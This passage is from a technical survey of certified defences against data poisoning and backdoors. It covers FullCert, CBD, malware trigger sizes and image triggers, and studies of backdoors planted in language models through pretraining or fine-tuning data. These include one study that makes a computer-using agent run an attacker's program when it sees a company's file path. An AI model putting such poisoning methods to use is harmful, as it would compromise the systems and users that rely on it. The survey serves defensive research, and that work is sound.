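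There is a more serious problem with the radius. For training examples with noise levels σ₁, …, σₙ, Qiao and colleagues give it as

( √( σ₁² + … + σₙ² ) / 2 ) × [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ]

If all the noise levels are equal, this is √n times RAB's radius. With 50 training examples, it is seven times as large. But Weber and colleagues proved that RAB's radius can't be increased without further knowledge of the learning algorithm, so the larger formula can't be a valid general guarantee. A sound version would divide each example's change by its own noise level before combining them:

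√( (‖δ₁‖/σ₁)² + … + (‖δₙ‖/σₙ)² ) < ½ × [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ]

The attacker would then do best to poison the examples with the least noise. This version still assumes that the attack doesn't change the noise levels, but Cert-SSB chooses them using the poisoned data.

Cert-SSB is therefore meant to cover whole-image triggers in the same sense as RAB, and its tests go up to a radius of 1.75. Any results that rely on the published formula overstate the protection.

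The approach may also work less well on large inputs. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that methods that adapt the noise to each input also perform worse as the number of features grows. It proposes reducing the number of dimensions before adding noise.

### FullCert and a limit on every value

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) lets the attacker change every feature of every training example and of the test input, but limits the l-infinity distance, so each value can move by at most a small amount, ε. Labels stay fixed.

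FullCert carries intervals through training the same way Abstract Gradient Training does. It starts with an interval for each training value, from ε below the original to ε above it. At test time, it combines the resulting parameter intervals with intervals for the test input.

This kind of guarantee is stronger than RAB's because it is deterministic and covers a trigger that would fool a cleanly trained model. But the intervals grow at every training step, as they do in Abstract Gradient Training. If a parameter lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the software subtracts a step between 0.1 and 0.2, the new interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5, so its width grows from 0.2 to 0.3. In real training, one step can correct the overshoot of the step before, but interval arithmetic always adds the widths together. Lorenz and colleagues show that the calculation starts to diverge once the interval for a parameter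 contains that parameter's best value.

They tested FullCert on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset with two features, and on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST.

| Dataset | Largest change to each value | Certified accuracy without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 75% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 0.0001 | 60% |

The untrained models were correct about half the time. Certified accuracy was higher when training began from a model pretrained on 100 examples, but the proof assumes that nobody has tampered with those examples.

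In its MNIST test, FullCert covers a whole-image trigger only if no pixel changes by more than 0.0001. Changing all 784 pixels by that amount gives an l2 distance of 0.0028. The per-pixel limit is about a fortieth of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, so an attacker who can supply only such files couldn't make any change within it. The certificate is therefore more relevant to data with finer measurements, such as sensor readings.

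Lorenz and colleagues ran FullCert and BagFlip under both kinds of limit. Each method certified predictions under its own limit, but its protection didn't extend to the other method's limit. They suggest that FullCert could allow larger changes if the attacker controlled only some of the training data, which is the assumption in Abstract Gradient Training.

### CBD and the detection of backdoored models

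A company that buys a finished model can't retrain it with noise or inspect the data behind it. For this situation, *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers a certified detector, which is guaranteed to flag any model that contains a certain kind of backdoor. The attacker may control the entire training process, so there is no limit on the number of poisoned examples. The defender needs only a small set of clean examples.

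CBD relies on a side effect of backdoors. A trigger that works reliably has to survive some noise, so most noisy copies of a triggered image must still get the attacker's target label. If the trigger is also small, the noisy copies of a clean image overlap with those of its triggered version, so many noisy copies of the clean image get the target label too.

To measure this, the defender takes one correctly classified image from each class and uses the model to label 1,024 noisy copies of each. For each label, the detector calculates the share of copies that received it, averages that share over all the images, and takes the largest average as the score. With ten classes, an ideal clean model would score about 0.1, while a backdoored model would score higher because one label keeps appearing for images of every class.

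To set a threshold, the defender trains several clean models on the small clean dataset and scores them. CBD flags the suspect model if it scores higher than almost all of them. The defender can also discard a fixed share of the highest scores as outliers, which lowers the threshold and catches more backdoors.

Write s for the threshold and Δ for the trigger's largest l2 size on the chosen images. Let π be the lowest share of noisy copies that receive the target label for any of these images when it carries the trigger. CBD guarantees an alarm if

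Δ < σ × [ Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s) ]

The reasoning is similar to RAB's. Removing the trigger shifts the noisy copies by at most Δ, so the share of noisy copies of the clean input that receive the target label must be at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ). The guarantee holds when this lower bound exceeds the threshold.

With σ = 1 and a threshold of 0.4, detection is guaranteed for triggers up to size 1.90 if they survive noise 95% of the time, but only up to 0.51 if they survive it 60% of the time. Stronger backdoors are therefore easier to certify, which is the opposite of what happens with defences that protect training.

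Xiang and colleagues trained 50 backdoored models for each of four image datasets. Each model had a different random trigger with an l2 size of at most 0.75, and every attack succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Detection certified | Actually detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
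| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

These are the best results over several noise levels and outlier settings. The attackers also poisoned between 7.8% and 15.3% of the training data, because many random triggers are hard for a model to learn at lower rates. Utomo and colleagues poisoned only 1% in their malware attack.

In separate tests with patterns blended into the image, CBD certified detection of 35% of the backdoors on GTSRB, 80% on SVHN and 40% on CIFAR-10. So it covers whole-image triggers, and its limit can be well above 0.75 if the trigger survives noise. In the example with a limit of 1.90, a pattern spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image could change each value by up to about 0.034, so the pattern that shifts every value by 0.04 would fall just outside the limit.

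The high detection rates come with more false alarms. For the three datasets other than TinyImageNet, CBD achieved the certified rates in the table by discarding the top 20% of clean scores as outliers. With that setting and the usual 5% significance level, the proven upper limit on the false alarm rate approaches 24% as the number of clean models grows. In the tests with blended patterns, CBD wrongly flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models.

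A buyer also can't check the condition for a particular model, because Δ and π depend on a trigger that only the attacker knows. If CBD raises no alarm, the model may be clean, or it may contain a backdoor outside the guarantee. For example, CBD neither detected nor certified the image-warping attack WaNet, although adding noise to test inputs and taking a vote quickly reduced the attack's success.

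Xiang and colleagues suggest that certified detection and certified training could eventually cover all backdoor attacks together. Training defences would stop weak attacks from succeeding, and detectors would catch strong ones. But the guarantees of RAB and CBD both require the attacker's changes to be small. A large pattern that a model learns well and that survives noise can exceed both limits.

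## The view that realistic attacks fall outside the certified limits

A certificate that covers only three altered features, or only a pattern too faint to see, gives little protection if working attacks change more than that. Researchers have measured what attackers change in programs, pictures and the text that language models learn from, and most of the triggers exceed the limits that current certificates can offer. Some attacks need no change to the test input, and certificates whose only limit is on the number of poisoned examples can cover those.

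### How many features a malware trigger sets

In their 2020 experiments, Severi and colleagues first let the attacker choose freely among all 2,351 features in the original edition of EMBER. The attacker used an eight-feature trigger and poisoned 6,000 (1%) of the 600,000 files used to train a set of decision trees. When the trigger was added to malware that a clean classifier had caught, the backdoored classifier detected less than 3% of it. With only 1,500 poisoned files, it still missed more than half. A neural network was more resistant to the attack. It detected about 5% of the malware with a 32-feature trigger, and less than 1% with 128 features.

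An attacker who has to edit real programs has fewer features to work with. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which sorts items such as text strings into a fixed set of counters, and an attacker can't easily set those counters to chosen values. That leaves 35 features the attacker can edit directly, of which Severi and colleagues kept 17 that don't depend on one another. With only those 17 and 1% poisoning, the attack on the decision trees succeeded between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the trigger's values. Doubling the number of poisoned files raised the success rate to roughly that of the unrestricted attack.

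Severi and colleagues also added these triggers to real programs, 100 harmless and 100 malicious, and ran the modified programs in a test environment. They couldn't add the trigger to some files, mostly because the files were already too large. Every harmless program they could modify kept its benign label, and between 61% and 66% of the modified malware still behaved maliciously.

Utomo and colleagues repeated this kind of attack on newer data, changing 17 of 2,381 features in the 2018 edition of EMBER and 19 of 2,568 in the 2024 edition. They kept the trigger features fixed but varied their values and the choice of harmless files to poison. The table compares the most successful trigger in each setting with a stealthier one from the 2020 work, all at 1% poisoning. The detection rate is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest, a program that looks for unusual examples, found in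 the training data.

| Edition | Files to poison | Most successful trigger: success | Detected | Stealthier trigger: success | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Picked at random | 77.7% | 100% | 46.9% | 0.1% |
| 2018 | Chosen deliberately | 98.9% | 99.7% | 86.9% | 0% |
| 2024 | Picked at random | 17.4% | 98.6% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | Chosen deliberately | 99.1% | 100% | 72.3% | 2.6% |

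The success rates are for a company that trains on all the poisoned files. If it ran the detector first, it would find nearly all the files poisoned with the most successful triggers, but almost none of those poisoned with the stealthier one. On the 2024 data, another trigger had a success rate of 98.9% and a detection rate of only 10.3%.

Utomo and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only the lists of numbers that describe the files, not the executable programs themselves. This limits the results considerably, because an attacker might not be able to build working malware with the same values, as happened with much of the malware in the 2020 test. Utomo and colleagues also tested only decision-tree classifiers.

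### Triggers for one family of malware

A malware author has little reason to protect other people's malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied triggers designed to work on only one family of related programs by relying on features that the family already shares. The dataset contained about 150,000 Android apps with 10,000 features each, and the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training set. Across ten families, triggers of 17 to 47 features let through 74% to 98% of the chosen family and 9% to 66% of other malware.

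This selectivity helps the attacker evade defences that search a model for a trigger that works on every input. In these experiments, one such detector almost always recognised an ordinary backdoor but did little better than guessing against the selective ones. Uncertified defences may catch up. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), a method for repairing a backdoored malware classifier, reportedly cut attack success from 100% to almost 0%. Selectivity gives the attacker no advantage against a certificate, because a certificate covers one file at a time and holds whether or not the trigger would work on others. The attack can evade the certificate only by using too large a trigger or poisoning too many examples for it to cover.

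The next table brings the measured trigger sizes together. Severi and colleagues also attacked classifiers for PDF documents and Android apps.

| Study | Files | Features in the trigger | Features in total | Share | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | Windows, any feature | 8 | 2,351 | 0.3% | 1% | Over 97% |
| Severi and colleagues | Windows, editable features | 17 | 2,351 | 0.7% | 1% | 17–44% |
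| Severi and colleagues | PDF | 30 | 135 | 22% | 1.5% | 79% |
| Severi and colleagues | Android | 30 | 545,000 | 0.006% | 2% | 57% |
| Utomo and colleagues | Windows, 2018 edition | 17 | 2,381 | 0.7% | 1% | 6–99% |
| Utomo and colleagues | Windows, 2024 edition | 19 | 2,568 | 0.7% | 1% | 3–99% |
| Yang and colleagues | Android, one family | 17–47 | 10,000 | 0.2–0.5% | 0.1% | 74–98% |

### Why one edit moves many features

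The counts in the table mostly cover features that the attacker sets on purpose. Editing a real file usually changes other features too, because the features describe overlapping properties of the file. For example, adding a writable section to a Windows program increases both the number of writable sections and the total number of sections. Severi and colleagues therefore dropped features linked in this way from their triggers, and in the PDF experiments they measured each file again after editing it.

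Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they put their triggers into real apps. To add one feature, they had to insert working code, which often added other features too. This increased the trigger for one family from 23 features to 53, and it still let 92% of that family through. For another family, they had suitable code for only six of the trigger's features, but the trigger still succeeded 79% of the time.

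Features that describe the whole file are the most sensitive. Suppose the features include each of the 256 possible byte values' share of the file. If an attacker appends a run of zeros, the share of zeros rises and the share of every other value in the file falls. This one edit changes up to 256 features, most of them slightly. A certificate that counts changed features has to allow for all of them, whereas a distance limit might still cover the edit if the run is short.

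A defender can reduce this problem by grouping features that change together, as in the weather station example. For programs, though, the groups could be very large, since inserting a single piece of code can affect the file's size, imports, text strings and byte counts at once.

### Sparse, but beyond current certificates

Supporters of feature limits can reply that 17 features out of 2,381 is still less than 1%. Every trigger in the table except the one for PDFs is also below 1%. If attackers need to change so few features, limiting the number of changed features is the right approach, and only the size of the limit is wrong.

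The size is still a serious problem. The median certificates on tabular data covered between one and four features, and PECAN's networks for EMBER were trained to resist changes to three. Seventeen features is about four to 17 times the number these certificates covered. Whether a change is "sparse" also depends on the comparison. Yang and colleagues found that an average app has only about 50 of the 10,000 possible features, so adding 47 more could nearly double the number present.

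In the worked example for BagFlip, with noise that leaves each feature unchanged 90% of the time, one altered feature required 94.4% agreement. By the same calculation, for 17 altered features, only about nine votes in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) can be wrong, even if nobody has poisoned the training data. More noise lowers the required agreement to 95% if each feature is flipped 40% of the time, but about 950 of the 2,381 features in every file would then be wrong.

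Certification is easier to achieve when the models that vote each use a separate group of features. As few as 34 models, each using about 70 features, could certify a file against 17 altered features if they all agreed and the winning label also won ties. But this method's main guarantee doesn't cover newly submitted files.

The limit on the number of poisoned examples is less of a problem for defenders in some of these attacks than in others. Deep partition aggregation would need at least 12,000 models to withstand 1% poisoning on EMBER. The family-specific attack used only about 100 poisoned apps, so withstanding it would take at least 200 models, and each would still train on about 500 apps. A defence might therefore cover the poisoned training data in this attack long before it could cover the trigger.

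### Triggers that change the whole picture

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) define a trigger as any transformation of the input, such as flipping, squeezing or recolouring a picture. These changes follow simple rules, and a person may hardly notice some of them, but they can be very large by the measures that certificates use.

The table shows this for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. For the blend, the pattern and the picture typically differ by 0.4. The last two rows use a picture that is black on the left and white on the right.

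| Change | Pixels changed | l2 distance | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend in a pattern at 10% strength | 1,024 | 2.2 | At most 0.1 |
| Raise the red value by 0.1 everywhere | 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Move the edge between black and white by one pixel | 32 | 9.8 | 1 |
| Mirror the picture, if each part fills half of it | 1,024 | 55.4 | 1 |

All four changes are well outside an l2 limit of 0.75. Moving the edge is the least visible, yet its l2 distance is three times that of the red tint. This is why a distance limit is poorly suited to slight warps, such as the one in the WaNet attack. With 115 models, feature partition aggregation can certify at most 57 pixels, which could in principle cover the moved edge, but its median certificate on such pictures was 13 pixels. Mirroring changes every pixel by the largest possible amount, so a distance limit that allowed it for this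 picture would also allow any other picture.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov make the related criticism that a defence certified under one measure of change doesn't protect against attacks that are small under another, as the comparison of FullCert and BagFlip also showed. They add that some small changes ought to change the label. A short horizontal line at the top of a handwritten "1" makes it look like a "7", and a classifier certified to give the same label with or without that line would have to get one of the two digits wrong.

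Some effective triggers are small. In experiments on ImageNet, a single altered pixel produced the attacker's label 99% of the time, as did a nine-pixel pattern. A certificate for changes to a few pixels would cover these triggers, if anyone could certify a classifier for full-sized photographs at that limit.

### Triggers that the attacker doesn't add

Semantic backdoors respond to an ordinary property of the input, such as a car in an unusual colour or a particular name in a text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built one into a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, so that it would label any review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. It did this 98% of the time, while its accuracy on reviews in general stayed at about 91%. The reviews that triggered the backdoor were real, and their writers knew nothing about it.

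The attack also used a physical trigger, a toy that someone places in front of the camera. During training, the attack represented the toy with green and yellow rectangles. The finished model responded to the real toy in photographs from a zoo, again 99% of the time.

They conclude from such cases that certification doesn't help against semantic and physical backdoors. The certificates they have in mind prove that a small change to an input leaves its label the same. In the film example there is no small change, because the attacker never touches the review. In the zoo example, the toy may cover any number of pixels, depending on its distance from the camera, and the defender has no photograph of the same scene without it.

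This criticism is correct for certificates that limit the trigger, but it doesn't extend to those that limit the number of poisoned training examples. If the attacker leaves the test input alone, the attack is trigger-less poisoning, which deep partition aggregation covers. If the votes for "negative" lead by enough, no set of r poisoned reviews can make the classifier call this review positive, whatever name it mentions. The guarantee is even better here than for ordinary triggers, because the comparison is with a clean model's label for a normal review, while a clean model might also get an input with an added trigger wrong. A semantic backdoor therefore escapes such a certificate only if the attacker poisons more examples than the limit allows.

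This kind of certificate is less useful against a physical trigger. It can still show that poisoned examples didn't decide the label of the photograph with the toy in it, but not that a clean model would give the same label to the scene without the toy.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own attacks fall outside every certified limit on the number of poisoned examples for a different reason. The attacks altered the training program so that it created poisoned examples as it ran. The stored training data stayed clean, so a certificate about changes to that data doesn't apply. The experiments therefore show what backdoors can respond to, but not how many poisoned examples it takes to plant one.

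### Documents written from scratch

Language models learn mainly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish a page. An attacker can therefore write new documents and doesn't need to disguise a small change to someone else's. This is case (a), and any limit on how much the attacker can change a training input would be unrealistic.

Counting changed features also works poorly for the trigger. If each position in a text is a feature, inserting one word at the start shifts every later word by one place, so nearly every feature counts as changed.

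The most extensive measurements come from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. As is usual, larger models received more training text, and the largest was trained on over 20 times as many tokens (word fragments) as the smallest. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much more unpredictable the text was with the trigger than without it, and counted an increase of 50 on their scale as a success.

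With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The effect of the 250 documents was about the same for the smallest model, where they were 0.0035% of the training tokens, as for the largest, where they were 0.00016%. In smaller experiments with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

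The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that this made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training companies do afterwards.

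Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that for a more harmful backdoor. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program the attacker chose. One version of the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which users would include in their own requests. Like the film director's name, this trigger doesn't require the attacker to alter the test input.

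When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did so on 51.9% of requests, and one with 0.6 billion on 13.1%. Models trained without the poisoned documents never did. These percentages are not comparable with ordinary attack success rates, which count single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to reach 93% over 32 tries.

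The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. At the same poisoning rate, it worked on 10.5% of requests. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, it worked on 1.4% in a single training run. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, 250, for a backdoor that produces gibberish, so 250 shouldn't be taken as a constant for all backdoors. Harder behaviour that has to survive later training seems to take far more poisoned documents.

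### A count or a percentage

A limit on poisoned examples can be a number of documents or a share of the dataset, and the choice matters when datasets differ greatly in size. Suppose a certificate covers insertions of up to 0.001% of all documents, and that clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones in Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 1,680 tokens. The smallest model's usual training set of 12 billion tokens then contains about 7 million documents, and the certificate covers 71 insertions. The largest model's set of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents, and the certificate covers 1,548. The certificate would therefore cover an attack with 250 documents on the largest model but not on the smallest.

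Researchers who described attacks as percentages may instead have overstated how many documents an attacker needs. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest of these datasets would take about 155,000 documents. If 250 are enough, the attack is far more practical than the percentage suggested.

This is bad news for developers in general, but more hopeful for certified defences. If the attack size is fixed, a defender can set the limit as a number of documents and keep it the same as the dataset grows. Deep partition aggregation needs at least 500 models to withstand 250 inserted documents, however large the dataset is, so adding clean text gives each model more to learn from. This fits the lethal dose conjecture, which holds that the number of poisoned examples that can be tolerated grows with the dataset.

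The defence would still have severe drawbacks. Splitting 260 billion tokens into 500 parts would leave 520 million for each model. Souly and colleagues followed a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, by which 520 million tokens suit a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The defender would also have to run all 500 models and combine their votes for every token of an answer. The attack on agents at 0.1% poisoning took roughly 500,000 documents, and defending against it with the same method would need a million models with 100,000 tokens each, which would be useless.

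Later work on fine-tuning supports counting poisoned examples, though with different numbers. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, reports 161 training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. A run counted as successful if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples didn't predict the outcome.

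Adding clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to produce a backdoor alone, yet produce a reliable one once the defender mixes in clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model learn that the trigger distinguishes the poisoned ones. A company that diluted its poisoned data from 1% to 0.1% in this way might therefore end up with a worse model. A certificate for the old dataset also wouldn't cover the enlarged one, so the company would have to retrain its models on the enlarged dataset and count their votes again.

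## Whether any certificate can allow an arbitrary test input

No useful classifier can have a certificate with no limit on the trigger, however good the proofs or fast the computers. This matters to defenders because most of the triggers that researchers have measured exceed what current certificates cover. A short argument shows why a limit is necessary, and a variation on it shows how large a trigger a certificate can cover.

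### Why the classifier would have to be constant

Let f(x) be the label that a classifier trained on clean data gives to input x. Suppose a defence certifies that this label stays the same whatever the attacker puts in place of x. The attacker could substitute any input z, so the certificate can hold only if f(z) = f(x) for every z, which means the classifier gives every input the same label.

The argument requires only one such certificate and no poisoned examples, so it applies to every training method. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right only on inputs of that class, so its certified accuracy can't exceed the share of the largest class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The antivirus company could meet the condition by labelling every file malicious.

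### Half the distance to another class

Now suppose the attacker can change only some of the features. Let *x* and *z* be two correctly classified inputs that have different labels and differ in *m* features. Suppose a defence certifies *x* against changes to any *a* features and *z* against changes to any *b* features, where *a* + *b* is at least *m*.

If a is m or more, the certificate for x already covers z, which has a different label. Otherwise, start from x and copy a of the m differing features from z. The result, w, differs from x in a features and from z in the other m − a, which is no more than b. The first certificate requires w to have the same label as x, and the second requires it to have the same label as z. Both can't be true, so

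a + b ≤ m − 1

and no defence can certify both inputs against m/2 or more changed features.

The table shows two files that differ in four of five features, and a mixture of the two.

| File | Sections | Web addresses | Registry keys | File paths | Imported functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (x) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 30 |
| Malicious (z) | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 45 |
| Mixture (w) | 6 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 30 |

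The mixture is two changes away from each file. A defence can't certify both files against two changes, because the classifier would then have to label the mixture both benign and malicious. It could certify each file against one change, or the malicious file against three and the benign file against none. The company might prefer the second option because it worries more about missed malware. But the classifier would then label every file within three changes of the malicious one as malicious, including any harmless ones.

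The bound assumes that the certificate covers the mixture. If no working program could have those five values, a certificate that covers only working programs could exceed the bound. The bound applies to the defences with feature limits described so far, because they cover every combination of values within the limit.

Limiting an attacker to half of an input's features is no better than setting no limit. Any two inputs can be turned into the same third input by changing at most half the features of each, rounded up, so all the correctly labelled inputs that a defence certifies against such changes must belong to one class. This happens at 512 changed pixels for a CIFAR-10 photograph and at 1,191 changed features for a file in the 2018 edition of EMBER. Limiting the change to each value instead leads to a similar problem. If values run from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey picture is within 0.5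 per value of every possible picture, so no defence can certify pictures of two classes against changes of that size.

### When a wider certificate is wrong

Well before that point, a certificate can start to cover changes that turn an input into something else. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's horizontal line, which makes a "1" look like a "7", is a small example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, use "excessive invariance" for the general problem of a network failing to respond to changes that matter for its task.

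Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how small a change can make people see a different digit. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and copied parts of it into the original. Forty people labelled samples of the results. When the program tried to change as few pixels as possible, at least 70% of the people who saw the altered digit agreed on a new label in 55 of the 100 cases. The median change in these cases was 25 of the 784 pixels. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a "3" into a "5".

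The researchers then tested a classifier proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. On 100 digits the program altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but under its definition the original label remains correct even after the digit has become a different one.

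Undefended networks were more accurate on such changes. On the digits that people relabelled after a few pixels had changed, an undefended network matched the new labels 80% of the time, while five defended networks matched them between 27% and 58% of the time. Jacobsen, Behrmann and Papernot (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, also found that training a classifier to resist small changes made it more vulnerable to changes that alter the correct label.

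The half-distance bound limits certificates to 12 pixels each for a digit and its altered version if the two are 25 pixels apart and the defence labels both correctly. Feature partition aggregation had a median certificate of 12 pixels on MNIST, so there is little room for larger certificates if the defence must also label the altered digits correctly. Certified accuracy could still rise, because the test set contains only the original digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a classifier can be too robust and still score well if the dataset has no examples of different classes close together.

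A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is no easier than classification itself. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance under which any two inputs of the same class are closer than any two of different classes. A nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would never make a mistake.

### What each way out gives up

The constant-classifier argument has several assumptions, and a defender can escape it by dropping any of the four below.

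| Way out | Assumption it drops | What the defender can still guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models on the same triggered input | The label must match the original input's | Poisoned examples within the limit did not decide the label |
| Abstain on some inputs | Every input must get a label | Few wrong labels among the inputs presented |
| Detect backdoored models | The guarantee must cover each prediction | An alarm for certain kinds of backdoor |
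| Restrict which features outsiders control | The attacker can change every feature | The same label whatever values outsiders choose |

Letting the classifier abstain isn't enough if the defender compares each label with the original input's. The attacker could replace a malicious file with a genuine benign one, and the classifier would have to abstain on it. All the files it did label would therefore have the same label. Abstention helps when the trigger can change only a limited number of features. Two inputs that differ in m features can each have a certificate for up to m − 1 changes, because the classifier can abstain on the mixtures between them.

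To allow arbitrary inputs, the defender has to judge each label against the true class of the input that arrives. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee of this kind in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen without restriction. It makes few errors on the batch and would refuse few inputs from the same source as the training data. But the guarantee covers the error rate, not any particular file, and it assumes that the training examples are clean.

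Detection doesn't remove the need for a trigger limit either. CBD, for example, guarantees an alarm only for small triggers that survive noise.

The guarantee is clearest when the attacker can change only some features and the rest are protected. If the attacker can set the unprotected features to any values, a certified label can depend only on the protected ones. The highest possible certified accuracy is therefore that of the best classifier that uses only the protected features.

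Suppose an attacker can change everything about a file except whether an approved publisher has signed it. Out of 1,000 files, 400 are signed, and 380 of these are benign. Of the 600 unsigned files, 450 are malicious. A classifier that labels signed files benign and the rest malicious is right 83% of the time, and changing the other features can't affect its predictions. It would block 150 harmless files and let 20 malicious ones through, but no classifier can have a higher certified accuracy against this attacker. Malware detection has few protected features because the malware's author writes nearly everything in the file, whereas a sensor network may have many.

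### Backdoors and natural properties of the data

Defenders could avoid limits on the trigger if they could find and delete the poisoned examples. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no general method can do this, because the data naturally contain properties that work like triggers. Besides their own tennis-ball experiment, they cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made a classifier more likely to predict "deer". A detector that uses only the data has no basis for flagging hats planted on cats but not antlers on deer.

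Each existing defence therefore makes an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network, and attackers have designed examples that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues include deep partition aggregation in this list. They say it assumes that properties shared by many training examples are enough for good accuracy, and they consider this unrealistic because rare examples also matter. Their objection is a fair explanation of the method's small radii, but its certificates don't depend on the assumption. If rare examples matter, the models disagree more and the certified radius shrinks, but the remaining certificates are still valid.

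They assume that the trigger is stronger than every other property that occurs in the same number of examples. They define a property's strength as how much a model's output changes, on inputs with that property, when the training set gains one more example of it. They argue that if some natural property were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

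They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random subsets of each. To check the assumption, they used the known poisoned images to estimate how strongly the trigger affected each training image. In seven versions, a poisoned image had at least a 97% chance of ranking above a clean one on this estimate.

In the eighth, the figure was only 61%. About 2,500 images were poisoned, and a random half of the dataset contained so many of them that adding another made no difference. With subsets of 30% of the dataset, the figure rose to 99%. The method needs a successful trigger to be strong at the number of poisoned examples in the subsets, but its justification only establishes that the trigger is strong at some number.

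Without information on which images were poisoned, the method ranked them less accurately, scoring between 74% and 96%. Removing the top tenth, or the top fifth in the difficult version, was still enough to raise accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better in six versions but worse in the other two.

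If the method's assumptions hold, the poisoned images are provably the exact solution to an optimisation problem. But that problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the experiments used an approximate search without the same guarantee. An attacker might also accept a weak trigger, such as the malware triggers that worked only 17% to 44% of the time, and some natural property of the files might be a stronger trigger.

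Other researchers have tried to separate planted triggers from natural ones. *EX-RAY* (2021) treats a suspected trigger as natural if the internal features it changes overlap enough with those that distinguish the two classes. Antlers would probably pass this test, since they help distinguish deer from other animals. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that read program code, looks for properties that a model relies on to an abnormal degree, but concedes that the boundary with legitimate properties isn't always clear. Both approaches replace one assumption with another, as Khaddaj and colleagues would predict.

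### What theory rules out

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this intuition in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. The detector sees the training set, knows exactly how likely every clean example is, and has to decide whether the set contains poisoned examples. It must work for every possible source of clean data and almost every source of poison, as long as the two differ substantially. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can do better than random guessing in the worst case.

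When the number of possible examples is finite, detecting poison requires a dataset whose size is roughly the square root of that number. The reason resembles the birthday problem, since the poison might come from a hidden subset of the possible examples, and the detector may have no evidence of this until examples start to repeat. For an error rate of 10%, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector would need at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for MNIST, but only about ten for the tiny Iris dataset.

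These are worst cases over all conceivable data, and real photographs and programs have far more structure. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific settings. They go too far in saying that their theorem explains why certified defences can't work in general against a capable attacker. The theorem is about deciding whether data are poisoned, and deep partition aggregation gives valid certificates without deciding this.

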